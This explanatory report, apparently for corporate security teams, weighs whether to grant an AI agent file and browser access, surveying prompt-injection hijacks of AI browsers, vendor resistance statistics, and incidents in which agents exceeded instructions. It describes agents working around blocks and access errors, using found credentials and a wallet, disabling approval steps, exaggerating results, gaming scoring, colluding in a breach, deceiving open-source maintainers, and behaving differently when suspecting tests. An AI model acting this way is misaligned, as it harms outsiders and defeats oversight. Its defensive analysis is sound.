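The formula is greatly simplified. An average can hide a single loss large enough to ruin a company, and a company might reasonably pay more than $100,000 a year to avoid such a loss. The three factors also affect one another. A more capable model may notice more things to try, which raises the number of attempts, and may get further after it escapes, which raises the harm. The number of attempts is the hardest factor to estimate, and a cyber rating gives the least information about it.

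### The rating as a guide to how strong the limits must be

The remaining view follows from the formula. A more skilled model is more likely to break a given boundary, so a company that wants to keep its expected loss steady must strengthen the boundary as the model improves, unless the model also makes fewer attempts.

After rating Astra Critical, OpenAI required stronger safeguards against people misusing the model and against unauthorized actions by the model itself. In its August advice, the NCSC tells organizations not to rely on developers' safeguards alone, because attackers can bypass them. It recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, with network connections blocked by default where possible.

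This view holds up best of the four, but only for part of the decision. The rating helps the team judge whether a sandbox is strong enough to keep the agent away from the payroll system, but not whether to put the contracts archive inside the sandbox, because the agent needs no hacking skill to do harm with files it can already open.

A harder objection is that ratings describe current models, so the limits a company bases on one model's rating may be too weak for its replacement. Clinton describes a similar problem at Anthropic, although it did not involve hacking.

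Anthropic built an agent to help when its production systems failed. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a document for the review afterwards, but it couldn't edit or delete anything in production. The worst outcome Clinton's team could imagine was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a chat channel that few people could see.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and kept everything else the same, including its tools, permissions and prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of the failure in an error record before the responsible person arrived. In its recorded reasoning, it noted that its own job was done and considered whether to fix the problem too. It had no access to the code, so it sent a Slack message asking another agent, which did have access, to write the fix. The second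 agent submitted the change for review, and a person checked it before it went into production.

Clinton presents this as a success, and in most respects it was. Code changes required human review, and that requirement held even though nobody had foreseen who would ask for the change. Anthropic, which also sells these agents, has since made such requests between agents a regular part of its incident response. The story would be less reassuring if the second agent had been able to push code by itself.

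Someone who thinks permissions decide everything could cite this case as support. Permission to message an agent that writes code is, in effect, permission to have code written, and Anthropic had granted it from the start. But the older model had never used the permission that way, so the team left it out of their worst case. The upgrade made the agent better at noticing what it could do with its existing access. The agent broke no boundary, and a cyber rating would not have predicted what happened.

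Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what they believe the current model can't do, and that they should plan for the models that will exist in six months. AISI's experience supports him, because models beat Zero Energy sooner than the institute had predicted. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If specialists can misjudge what models can do, a corporate security team should not assume that an agent won't find an unlocked file share.

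A company that followed this advice fully would build every boundary to withstand an excellent hacker, so it would not need the rating. Some companies should probably do that for their most valuable systems. But strong isolation costs money and gets in the way of work, so most companies will have some weaker boundaries. A rise in the rating from High to Critical is a good reason to look for them, including on machines where the vendor has replaced the model since the team approved the agent.

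### What refusal costs

Refusing the request would reduce the expected loss from an approved agent to zero, but the company would lose the agent's work. There is little published evidence of how much that work is worth. OpenAI reports that early customers used Astra to find discrepancies in financial statements, which is close to what the analyst wants. It also reports that its own engineers used the model to find a memory problem, and that the fix cut delays in a test environment by 96%. OpenAI sells the model and chose these examples, and they don't show how many hours the analyst would save.

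Suppose the agent would save work worth $60,000 a year, another invented figure. If the boundary is strong enough that only the $40,000 loss inside the folder remains, access is worth having. If the losses outside the boundary remain too, even the lower-rated model costs $140,000, which is more than it saves. In this example, access is worthwhile only if the boundary is strong, whichever model the team chooses.

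The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an agent may not be the best way to save time. They suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping those with little value. For example, the analyst's suppliers might send her their price lists if she asked.

Refusal can also fail to keep agents out. Clinton argues that saying no leads to shadow adoption, in which employees use agents without telling the security team. The company then has no record of what the agents did and usually no way to switch them off. An agent that an employee chooses herself may run with access to her whole account and no sandbox, so both the chance of success and the harm in the formula could be higher than with the agent the team refused. It might also run on a model whose rating nobody at the company has read.

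It is uncertain how often refusals have this effect. TechRadar's column reports that 98% of organizations have unsanctioned AI tools and that Mimecast sees about 8,000 pastes and uploads to such tools every hour. Those figures include people who paste a paragraph into a chatbot, which is much less risky than giving an agent write access to a shared drive. They also don't show that the employees had asked for an approved tool and been turned down. Both Clinton and the columnist work for companies that gain when employers buy products instead of saying no.

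Without limits, the argument would also let staff demand approval for any program they might otherwise install in secret. Companies often refuse software, and many can stop ordinary users from installing it on managed laptops. Shadow adoption is a stronger objection when the company can't enforce a refusal, or when a review is so slow that people stop waiting for it. Clinton himself blames most shadow adoption on slow official routes. A team that turns the analyst down should therefore check what her laptop would let her install anyway, and could offer her narrower access, such as a copy of one folder and a browser with no logins.

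## How often agents are hijacked by what they read

Some of the unauthorized attempts in the expected-loss formula begin with prompt injection, and developers now publish figures for how often it works. These figures vary widely, even for a single model. Claude Fable 5.1 followed planted instructions about once in a thousand attempts in one test and in more than half of attempts in another. To interpret such a figure, a security team needs to know who was attacking and under what conditions.

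### How a web page redirects an agent

Suppose the analyst's agent opens a supplier's price list. The harness fetches the page and passes its text to the model, along with the analyst's request and the developer's instructions. The page may contain text that a human visitor would never notice, such as an instruction for AI agents to open the contracts in the project folder and send them to some address. The model has to distinguish that instruction from the ones given by the analyst and the developer.

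The model usually ignores instructions planted in what it reads. When it doesn't, it sends the harness a request to open the contracts. The harness opens them and returns the contents to the model, because the agent has permission to read that folder. The model then calls another tool to send them out. Each step looks like normal work, and the analyst may still get a correct table of prices.

Current models ignore most planted instructions, so TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked* goes too far in attributing hijacking to agents being unable to tell data from instructions. But models have only learned to make that distinction, and nothing enforces it the way Windows enforces a file permission.

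Email works the same way, and the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes, and that it may hijack any agent that summarizes one of them.

A leak of this kind needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the attacker can't reach the agent. If the agent has no way to send anything out, it may still open the payroll file on the attacker's orders, but the attacker never receives it. (A hijacked agent could still delete the file, which requires no outside connection.)

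The analyst's request combines all three: a folder of contracts, a list of supplier websites and a browser. The browser is the hardest part to judge because data can leave through it in so many ways. Anthropic lists visiting addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the actions that an attacker could exploit. Even opening a web page sends a request to another machine, and that request can carry data. Limits on outbound traffic are meant to stop data from leaving in these ways.

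Agents also weaken a protection that browsers have had since 1995, which stops one website from reading another's data. It keeps a suspicious page in one tab from seeing the bank account in the next. An agent that works across tabs has to read both, as Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026) explains, and an attacker who controls the agent can use it to get around the protection.

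### AI browsers that researchers hijacked

Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, had a flaw of this kind that exposed files on the user's computer. Zenity Labs disclosed it in March 2026 as part of a group of vulnerabilities called PleaseFix. The attack began with a calendar invitation, which could look like one for an ordinary call or job interview. When the user asked Comet for help with the invitation, the agent also followed instructions hidden in it. It searched the user's files for documents with names like "passwords" and sent what it found to the attacker.

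She still got the answer she had asked for, so she had no obvious reason to suspect anything. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes a second version, in which the hijacked agent used the victim's password manager to steal logins or take over her account. The attacker didn't need a flaw in the password manager, because the agent was working inside a session she had already opened.

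Perplexity fixed the problem before Zenity published it. According to TechRadar, the browser now blocks the agent from opening local files, whatever its prompt, though the user still can. This is better than teaching the model to spot bad invitations, since it works even when the model is fooled. But it doesn't protect the email and other accounts where the user is signed in.

In a University of Washington study that Origo reported in July, four of seven AI browsers and browser assistants had serious weaknesses: ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Some attacks could store instructions in the agent's memory that took effect after the user had closed the original page. The researchers demonstrated an attack on Atlas.

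OpenAI and Perplexity objected that the researchers had not shown a complete attack. The objection is fair against any claim that thefts were imminent, but the Comet case shows that a complete attack was possible in at least one product. The other three, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Brave's Leo and Firefox's AI mode, were better protected, though some of Firefox's protection came from its assistant having the most limited functions.

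### Resistance in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tests and trains its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that can refine its attempts. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* describes an earlier one that ran attacks in simulation, used information about the target's reasoning, and tried again.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks, in which the malicious instructions sit in outside content, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. The failure rate fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476. OpenAI averaged these results over individual queries to the model and does not state whether the product's extra safeguards were on. Astra's training included attacks by this kind of opponent, so its score probably overstates its resistance to people who attack differently.

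Astra did even better, at 99.99%, on direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The indirect figure matters more to an employer, since the analyst isn't the one trying to hijack her agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that attacks on the previous generation also worked more often through tools and outside content than directly from the user.

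OpenAI's other main test used attacks written by people. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking AI models, supplied 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests. They covered coding, computer use and other tools, and were designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of being hijacked within 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. That is roughly a threefold improvement, compared with an eighteenfold one in the GPT-Red test.

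In a third test, OpenAI gave each model a browsing task with no internet connection, but with access to a simulated message board full of improper requests from other agents, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples. Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behavior, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol follows such instructions in normal use.

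Buyers can't make the same comparison for every vendor. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in June, it found no published injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models and a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks. OpenAI has since dropped that test because its newer models do too well on it.

### Anthropic's results by type of work

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, show that the risk of hijacking depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, Fable 5.1 had a 0.1% chance of being hijacked in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran Fable 5.1 without the safeguards designed for prompt injection, but with its ordinary classifiers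 for dangerous requests on.

Anthropic has two main safeguards against injection. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier can block a dangerous action before it happens. "Auto mode" combines the two. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without protection in three kinds of work:

| Work and attacker | Successful attempts, injection safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios breached at least once, off / on |
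|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| Browser use, professional red-teamers | 2.64% | 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

The automated attackers came from a Gray Swan tool called Shade and had 200 tries at each scenario. Shade practices on the same scenarios it later uses in the test. A real attacker rarely knows the target so well, and 200 attempts might attract attention, so Anthropic treats the stronger coding attacker as a stress test. For both coding attackers, the probes stopped just over three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the stronger one still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

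The browser test is closest to the analyst's request because it ran inside Claude Cowork. Red-teamers had written the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and each attack had ten tries. None succeeded with auto mode on. The results without safeguards are for a setup Cowork doesn't offer, because its probes always run. An employee who leaves auto mode off has the probes but not the second classifier, and Anthropic's browser results don't cover that combination. The company's administrators should find out which setting the analyst would have.

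Zero breaches in 110 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to 2.7% of such attacks could still succeed, at the 95% confidence level. But the sample wasn't random, and nobody had adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1.

One of Anthropic's other safeguards sometimes made injection easier. When a classifier flags a request to Fable as involving dangerous hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack occurred when Opus 4.8 answered, with no hijacks among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 was answering in 20 of the 29 attacks that succeeded without safeguards.

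This doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted those attacks, because the classifier didn't divert requests at random. The switch also did no harm in the Gray Swan test, where the two models had nearly the same failure rate. But because of the switch, an employer who approves Fable is also approving Opus 4.8 for some requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 keeps this arrangement, although it blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1.

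In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited a test in which no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But the previous December, Fox News reported that OpenAI had compared prompt injection to scams, which people can reduce but never eliminate. The NCSC also warned that month that it might never be fully mitigated.

Later evidence favors the more pessimistic view for agents in general. With auto mode on, Opus 5 again had no failures in the newer browser test, but the stronger coding attacker succeeded against it in 91% of attempts without probes and 18% with them. Its Gray Swan result also rose from 2.0% within 15 attempts in July to 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card, after Anthropic added 670 attacks and changed some test conditions. Resistance figures can worsen without any change to the model because attackers improve.

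### From one attack to many

A 99.79% success rate sounds nearly perfect, but an attacker may only need to succeed once. If an agent resists each attack with probability *r*, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − *r*ⁿ. OpenAI's figures then give:

| Number of attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol (96.23%) | GPT-6 Astra (99.79%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
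| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 88% |

An attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 18 attacks on Sol, or about 330 on Astra. The improvement delays a casual attacker for a long time, but does much less to slow someone who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost.

The calculation assumes that every attack has the same chance of working and that one result does not affect the next. This was far from true in Anthropic's first coding test, where 9.26% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had been an independent draw at that rate, the odds against any given scenario withstanding 200 attempts would have been hundreds of millions to one, yet nine of the 40 did. Some scenarios were evidently much easier to attack than others, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one success.

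If someone sends a thousand copies of one email to a company whose agents all run Astra, that is closer to one attack than to a thousand independent ones. At OpenAI's rate, the average would still be about two hijacked agents, but the number might well be zero or several hundred. A company might prefer two small incidents to a slight chance of several hundred at once. An attacker who sees what fails and rewrites the message may also succeed more often than the formula predicts, especially if nobody notices the early attempts.

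Every item in the tests was an attack, and Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models. Most supplier websites presumably contain no attacks, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary browsing. To estimate the risk in daily use, a company would also need to know how often its agents meet an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents read 50,000 pages a month and that one page in 10,000 contains an attack. They would encounter five attacks that month, and the chance of being hijacked at least once would be about 1% for Astra and 17% for Sol. If someone targeted the company with 100 attacks, the chances would be the 19% and 98% in the table. So the finance department, which receives invoices from strangers, may need stronger limits than a team that reads only internal documents, even if both use the same agent.

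### Whether better hackers are harder to hijack

In OpenAI's results, Astra, which is rated Critical for cyber capability, resisted injection better than Sol, which is rated High, in every test. OpenAI also trained Astra more heavily against planted instructions, and it credits that training for the gain. Because the models differ in both hacking skill and training, a buyer can't tell from these results which one made the difference, or conclude that a high cyber rating predicts resistance.

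The results for Claude Opus 5 come closer to separating cyber capability from resistance to injection. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026), and it is well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Yet it resists injection substantially better than Opus 4.8. In the later tests without injection safeguards, it also did better than Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. Attackers succeeded in 2.09% of browser attempts against Opus 5 and 6.04% against Fable 5. In computer use, the rates were 0.18% and 2.50%.

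The pattern wasn't uniform, since Opus 5 did slightly worse than Fable 5 against the stronger coding attacker. Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, had the lowest rate in the browser test without safeguards (0.28%) but did worse than Opus 5 in computer use. Sonnet's low rates in coding are harder to interpret, because none of its requests there went to the older Opus 4.8. Given these results and the weak correlation Dziemian and colleagues found between general capability and resistance, a buyer has little reason to infer one from the other.

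Hacking skill matters more after a hijack. Astra broke ten times as many containment programs as Sol in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, so an attacker who hijacked Astra might be about ten times as likely to get out of a weak sandbox. Whether Astra's better resistance to hijacking makes up for that depends on which test the team trusts. The expected loss outside the sandbox would fall by almost half with the eighteenfold improvement against GPT-Red, but would roughly triple with the threefold improvement against Gray Swan's human attackers.

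This is only a rough comparison. Sandbox Bench told the models to break out, whereas in normal use Astra's refusal training and classifiers might stop a hijacked agent from trying. A hijacked agent could also do most of the harm that Gray Swan's attackers attempted, such as stealing files or making payments, with the access it already has. For those attacks, Astra's better resistance would help the analyst's company, and its greater skill would not make the company worse off.

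## How often agents exceed their instructions

An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker's help. In June 2026, an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet while working on a task and used it to buy something the task required. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that the model considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the wallet's details were public and the money was probably abandoned.

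Agents usually exceed their instructions while working on a legitimate task. In programming work, OpenAI attributes most cases to eagerness to finish and a loose reading of the user's instructions, which lead the model to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. Developers now publish rates for this behavior, and OpenAI's range from zero to 64% depending on the model and the test.

### Tests in which something blocks the agent

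After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with a honeypot, a decoy that a well-behaved model should leave alone. The test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model proves that it has exploited a flaw by retrieving hidden text. The honeypot was a second hidden text, planted in the software around the test. Reaching it took about as much work as solving an easy ExploitGym problem, so a model could hardly do so by accident. OpenAI's safeguards monitored the test but did not intervene.

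At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, even though it solved its assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had reported a rate of 56% for Sol two days earlier, and its launch announcement gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. Astra's rate is zero in all three accounts.

An office agent is more likely to run into an error message than a decoy, and OpenAI has two tests of how agents respond to being blocked. In the first, another AI model, auto-review, had just rejected one of the agent's actions with an instruction not to try anything similar. Sol tried again or looked for a way around the rejection in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the work environment blocked the agent, for example with an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs, and Astra in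 19%.

That 19% is the most relevant of these figures for the finance analyst, because some supplier websites will probably refuse to show prices without a customer login. Her agent should then report that it couldn't get those prices instead of trying to get around the login. OpenAI points out that the stakes in this test were mostly low and that the product's other controls, which were off, would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

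Astra obeyed an explicit refusal every time but ignored a warning or error in about one run in five. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the wording of the refusal may not fully explain the gap.

Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer can't compare these percentages with OpenAI's, because the two companies gave their models different opportunities to exceed their instructions.

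Both companies' newest results are much better than their previous ones, but a new model can also be worse. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 had, although the rates were low.

### Tests closer to office work

OpenAI also tested its models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. It made the tasks difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI found that without further guidance, Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%.

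Customers get a version with a confirmation policy, which requires the model to stop and ask the user in certain cases, such as before a purchase. With that policy, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. Astra's rate was about 63% lower than Sol's with the policy, compared with 82% lower without it. OpenAI quotes customers a figure of 89% for what seems to be a similar test.

The best evidence about everyday work comes from a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor graded what Sol and Astra did. A "severity 3" flag meant behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading sensitive files to an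 unapproved service.

Astra received 34 flags at that level or above, about one in every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one in every 740. Milder flags, for things like exaggerating how well the work had gone, were far more common. Astra received them on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%.

In one of Astra's serious cases, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, the user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every permission available across chat, source code and task systems, and switched off the approval step for individual actions.

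Astra did better overall, but the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Such searches are risky on an office laptop, where mail and storage programs keep access tokens.

| OpenAI test | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy in the hardest hacking tasks | Safeguards only observing | 55.4% | 0% |
| Rejection by auto-review | Product safeguards off | 5% | 0% |
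| Warnings and access errors | Product safeguards off | 64% | 19% |
| Office tasks | No confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office tasks | Confirmation policy on, as for customers | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replay of internal coding tasks | Serious flags only | 0.135% | 0.063% |

If a company's agents did 10,000 tasks a month and behaved like those in the replay, the company could expect about 6 serious flags a month with Astra and 13 with Sol. The real numbers might be quite different, because OpenAI's engineers have more privileged access than most office workers, and the monitor may have missed some cases and misjudged others. OpenAI treats the replay mainly as evidence about its own internal use.

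The expected-loss formula uses these rates as the number of attempts. Astra is better than Sol at escaping a weak sandbox, so it would have to try about one-tenth as often to offset that. Its rate was that low or lower with the decoy and with auto-review, but not on the other two measures. It ignored warnings about a third as often as Sol and received about half as many serious flags in the replay.

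### Simulated attacks on outsiders

AISI got a worse result from Astra than OpenAI's results of zero would suggest. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real person or system was at risk.

In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that the real target will later install. Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive its developers, and made some honest contributions first to win their trust. OpenAI published these findings in Astra's system card. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket,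 points out that OpenAI left them out of the launch announcement.

The instructions for those 499 runs did not specify whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. In the first set, Astra often discussed the limits of the exercise in its reasoning and then crossed them. It asked for permission in many cases, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

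The same difference in wording probably doesn't explain why Astra never touched OpenAI's decoy, because the honeypot test also relied on the model to recognize an unstated limit. Astra probably behaved differently because the two tests offered different opportunities. OpenAI penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions during training, and Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without applying the same rule to strangers' software. OpenAI acknowledges that two planted services in unusually hard hacking problems provide limited evidence about other tasks.

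A count of zero applies only to the opportunity the testers gave the agent, and perhaps to similar ones. The drop from 60 to 2 is more useful to a security team, because any team can tell an agent what it must not do. Teams should do this, but an instruction can't stop an agent from ignoring it, and two runs in 500 would still be too many for a payroll system.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it identifies its situation as a possible test than it would at work. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, checked Astra for deception and sabotage. Statements that the model might be in an evaluation appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 27.7% at the lower of the two settings.

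In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider low rates like Astra's substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers and users intend. Apollo had only three days for its tests.

If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, its misbehavior rate in the other runs is the measured rate divided by the fraction of runs in which it doesn't suspect one. A measured rate of 3% would mean 6% in the other runs if the model suspected a test in 50% of runs, and 30% if it suspected one in 90%. Evaluators can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and Transformer notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may suspect tests more often than Apollo's figures show.

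OpenAI's replay allows a partial check. Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Without the tasks where either did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't explain its better result in the replay.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra might be faking good conduct, and that it could pass many of OpenAI's tests even if it were. More tests of the same kind can't rule that out. But Astra worked around warnings in 19% of runs and attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation, so it was not hiding every fault from its testers.

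The same suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercise was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked open-source projects only because it knew they weren't real, the 12% figure is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But in at least one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a model attacked real companies after persuading itself that they were part of an exercise.

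### Incidents in which a model broke a boundary

In two of the year's best-documented incidents, a model got through a real barrier. The first was the Hugging Face breach, which happened while models were taking a hacking test. Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents were discussing when they began to look for another way to pass.

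Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also took part. The agents obtained production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the answers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined partly because they were inclined to help the other agents.

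OpenAI found that its own training was one reason its models exceeded their instructions. Models had sometimes received credit for tasks they completed by going beyond what they were allowed to do, which made them more likely to do so again. The company's main security lesson was not to rely on a single barrier, because a model may find a flaw in it that nobody knew about.

In the second incident, no one had told the agent to hack anything. In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried to get non-public data from one government institute, failed, and turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance program. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a flaw that let it in. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained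 a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Ministers were angrier that OpenAI did not notify the government until September. The portal was an old system, and the government decided to move its data to a better-protected one.

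*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two further cases that OpenAI classed as critical. In one, according to Financiarul, a model that was supposed to look up public information entered an organization's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. In the other, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital-bed data, and the model kept trying until it found a way around the controls. Like the Medicare agent, both models were trying to look something up, which is much of what the analyst wants her agent to do.

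### Incidents in which people left a way open

Anthropic's three incidents required much less skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real organizations' systems. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

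In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's application while looking for its fictional target.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks read 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

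Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection explains how the models got out, and the false prompt explains much of what they did next. But the prompt doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which had worked out that it was false. Anthropic also admits that it doesn't want Mythos 5 to go to the lengths it did.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access so that they could download tools. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, and the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that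 in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

Some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, although agents also overstepped in runs where it had one. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed their training made this unnecessary. AISI had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough as models improved. It now wants containment that works whether or not a model tests it.

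The rate of overstepping was very high in AISI's tests (10 of 122 runs) and very low in Anthropic's (six in 141,006), but neither figure is an estimate for office use. AISI combined a hard hacking task with open internet access and disabled filters, while Anthropic searched a huge collection of tests, most of which presumably gave Claude no way to leave the test environment.

### What carries over to an office laptop

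Much of this evidence does not carry over to ordinary corporate use. Three of the four main incidents happened during hacking tests, and in all four the models ran without the usual product safeguards. Some of OpenAI's agents also had far more reasoning time than its customers can buy. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its normal product setup could cut attacks on off-limits infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. However, each company was judging its own product, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave some attacks.

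On May 8, during training, an OpenAI agent was given an ordinary office task, completing a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access and couldn't open the files. After working on the problem for a long time, it tried and failed to compromise an internal service to reach the internet. Agents doing office work at a company are more likely to share its motive, finishing a blocked task, than to attempt the same kind of hacking.

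The analyst can reduce this pressure by asking for the prices on public pages and a list of suppliers that require a login, rather than a complete table of prices. The agent can then finish without getting past any login pages. AISI's experience with explicit limits suggests that she should also tell it not to use credentials it happens to find.

Agents also exceed their instructions outside the laboratory. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, collects 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own safety reports, so the collection depends on what developers choose to publish and can't be used to estimate how often agents exceed their instructions.

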